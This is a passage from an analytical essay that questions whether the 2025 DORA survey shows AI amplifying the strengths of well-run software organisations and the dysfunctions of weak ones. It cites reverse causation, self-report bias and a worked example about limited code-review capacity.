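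### Whether DORA's data show amplification

A 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme at Google, did most to link the word "amplifier" with AI at work. DORA collected answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, along with more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative material. DeBellis and colleagues conclude that AI magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

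To support that claim, the data would need to show how strong and weak organisations each perform with little AI and with a lot. AI would be magnifying the weak organisations' dysfunction only if they did worse with it than without it. As with individual users, a wider gap between the strong and the weak would not be enough to show this.

The abstract of DeBellis and colleagues' report states the conclusion without supporting figures. A longer summary, InfoQ's *AI Is Amplifying Software Engineering Performance, Says the 2025 DORA Report*, reports that about 90% of developers use AI at work and around two thirds say they rely on it heavily, but these figures don't show whom AI helps. The summary also lists practices associated with getting more out of AI, such as a clear policy on its use, well-kept internal documentation, careful code review and working in small steps. This list is more relevant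 because it suggests that the benefit of AI depends on how a company works. However, the summary gives no figure for how much worse a badly run company does with AI than without it.

Reverse causation and self-report are problems here too. Well-run companies may introduce AI more carefully and may already have been improving faster. People who like their employer may rate its documentation, AI tools and results highly, which would make the three ratings correlate.

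Even if the gap does widen, the cause may not be amplification in the sense of this comparison. According to InfoQ, AI increases how much code is written and how fast, and can make reviewing it harder. Imagine two teams that each write and release ten changes a week. One could review 25 a week and the other only 12. With AI, both write 20. The first team releases all 20, while the second reviews and releases 12 and either adds the other eight to a backlog each week or releases them unreviewed. AI doubled the number of changes each team writes, so the difference comes from the second team's limited capacity for review, which did not matter when it wrote only ten.

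In that example, the model did not do better work for the good team than for the bad one. The two teams might have written identical prompts and received identical code. "Amplifier" in DORA's sense is therefore close to Toyama's theory about institutions, in which technology does more for those who already have the capacity to use it. That is a reasonable hypothesis about companies, and the Kenyan experiment had a similar result among small businesses, but it gives little support to the claim that a language model amplifies the quality of what an individual types.
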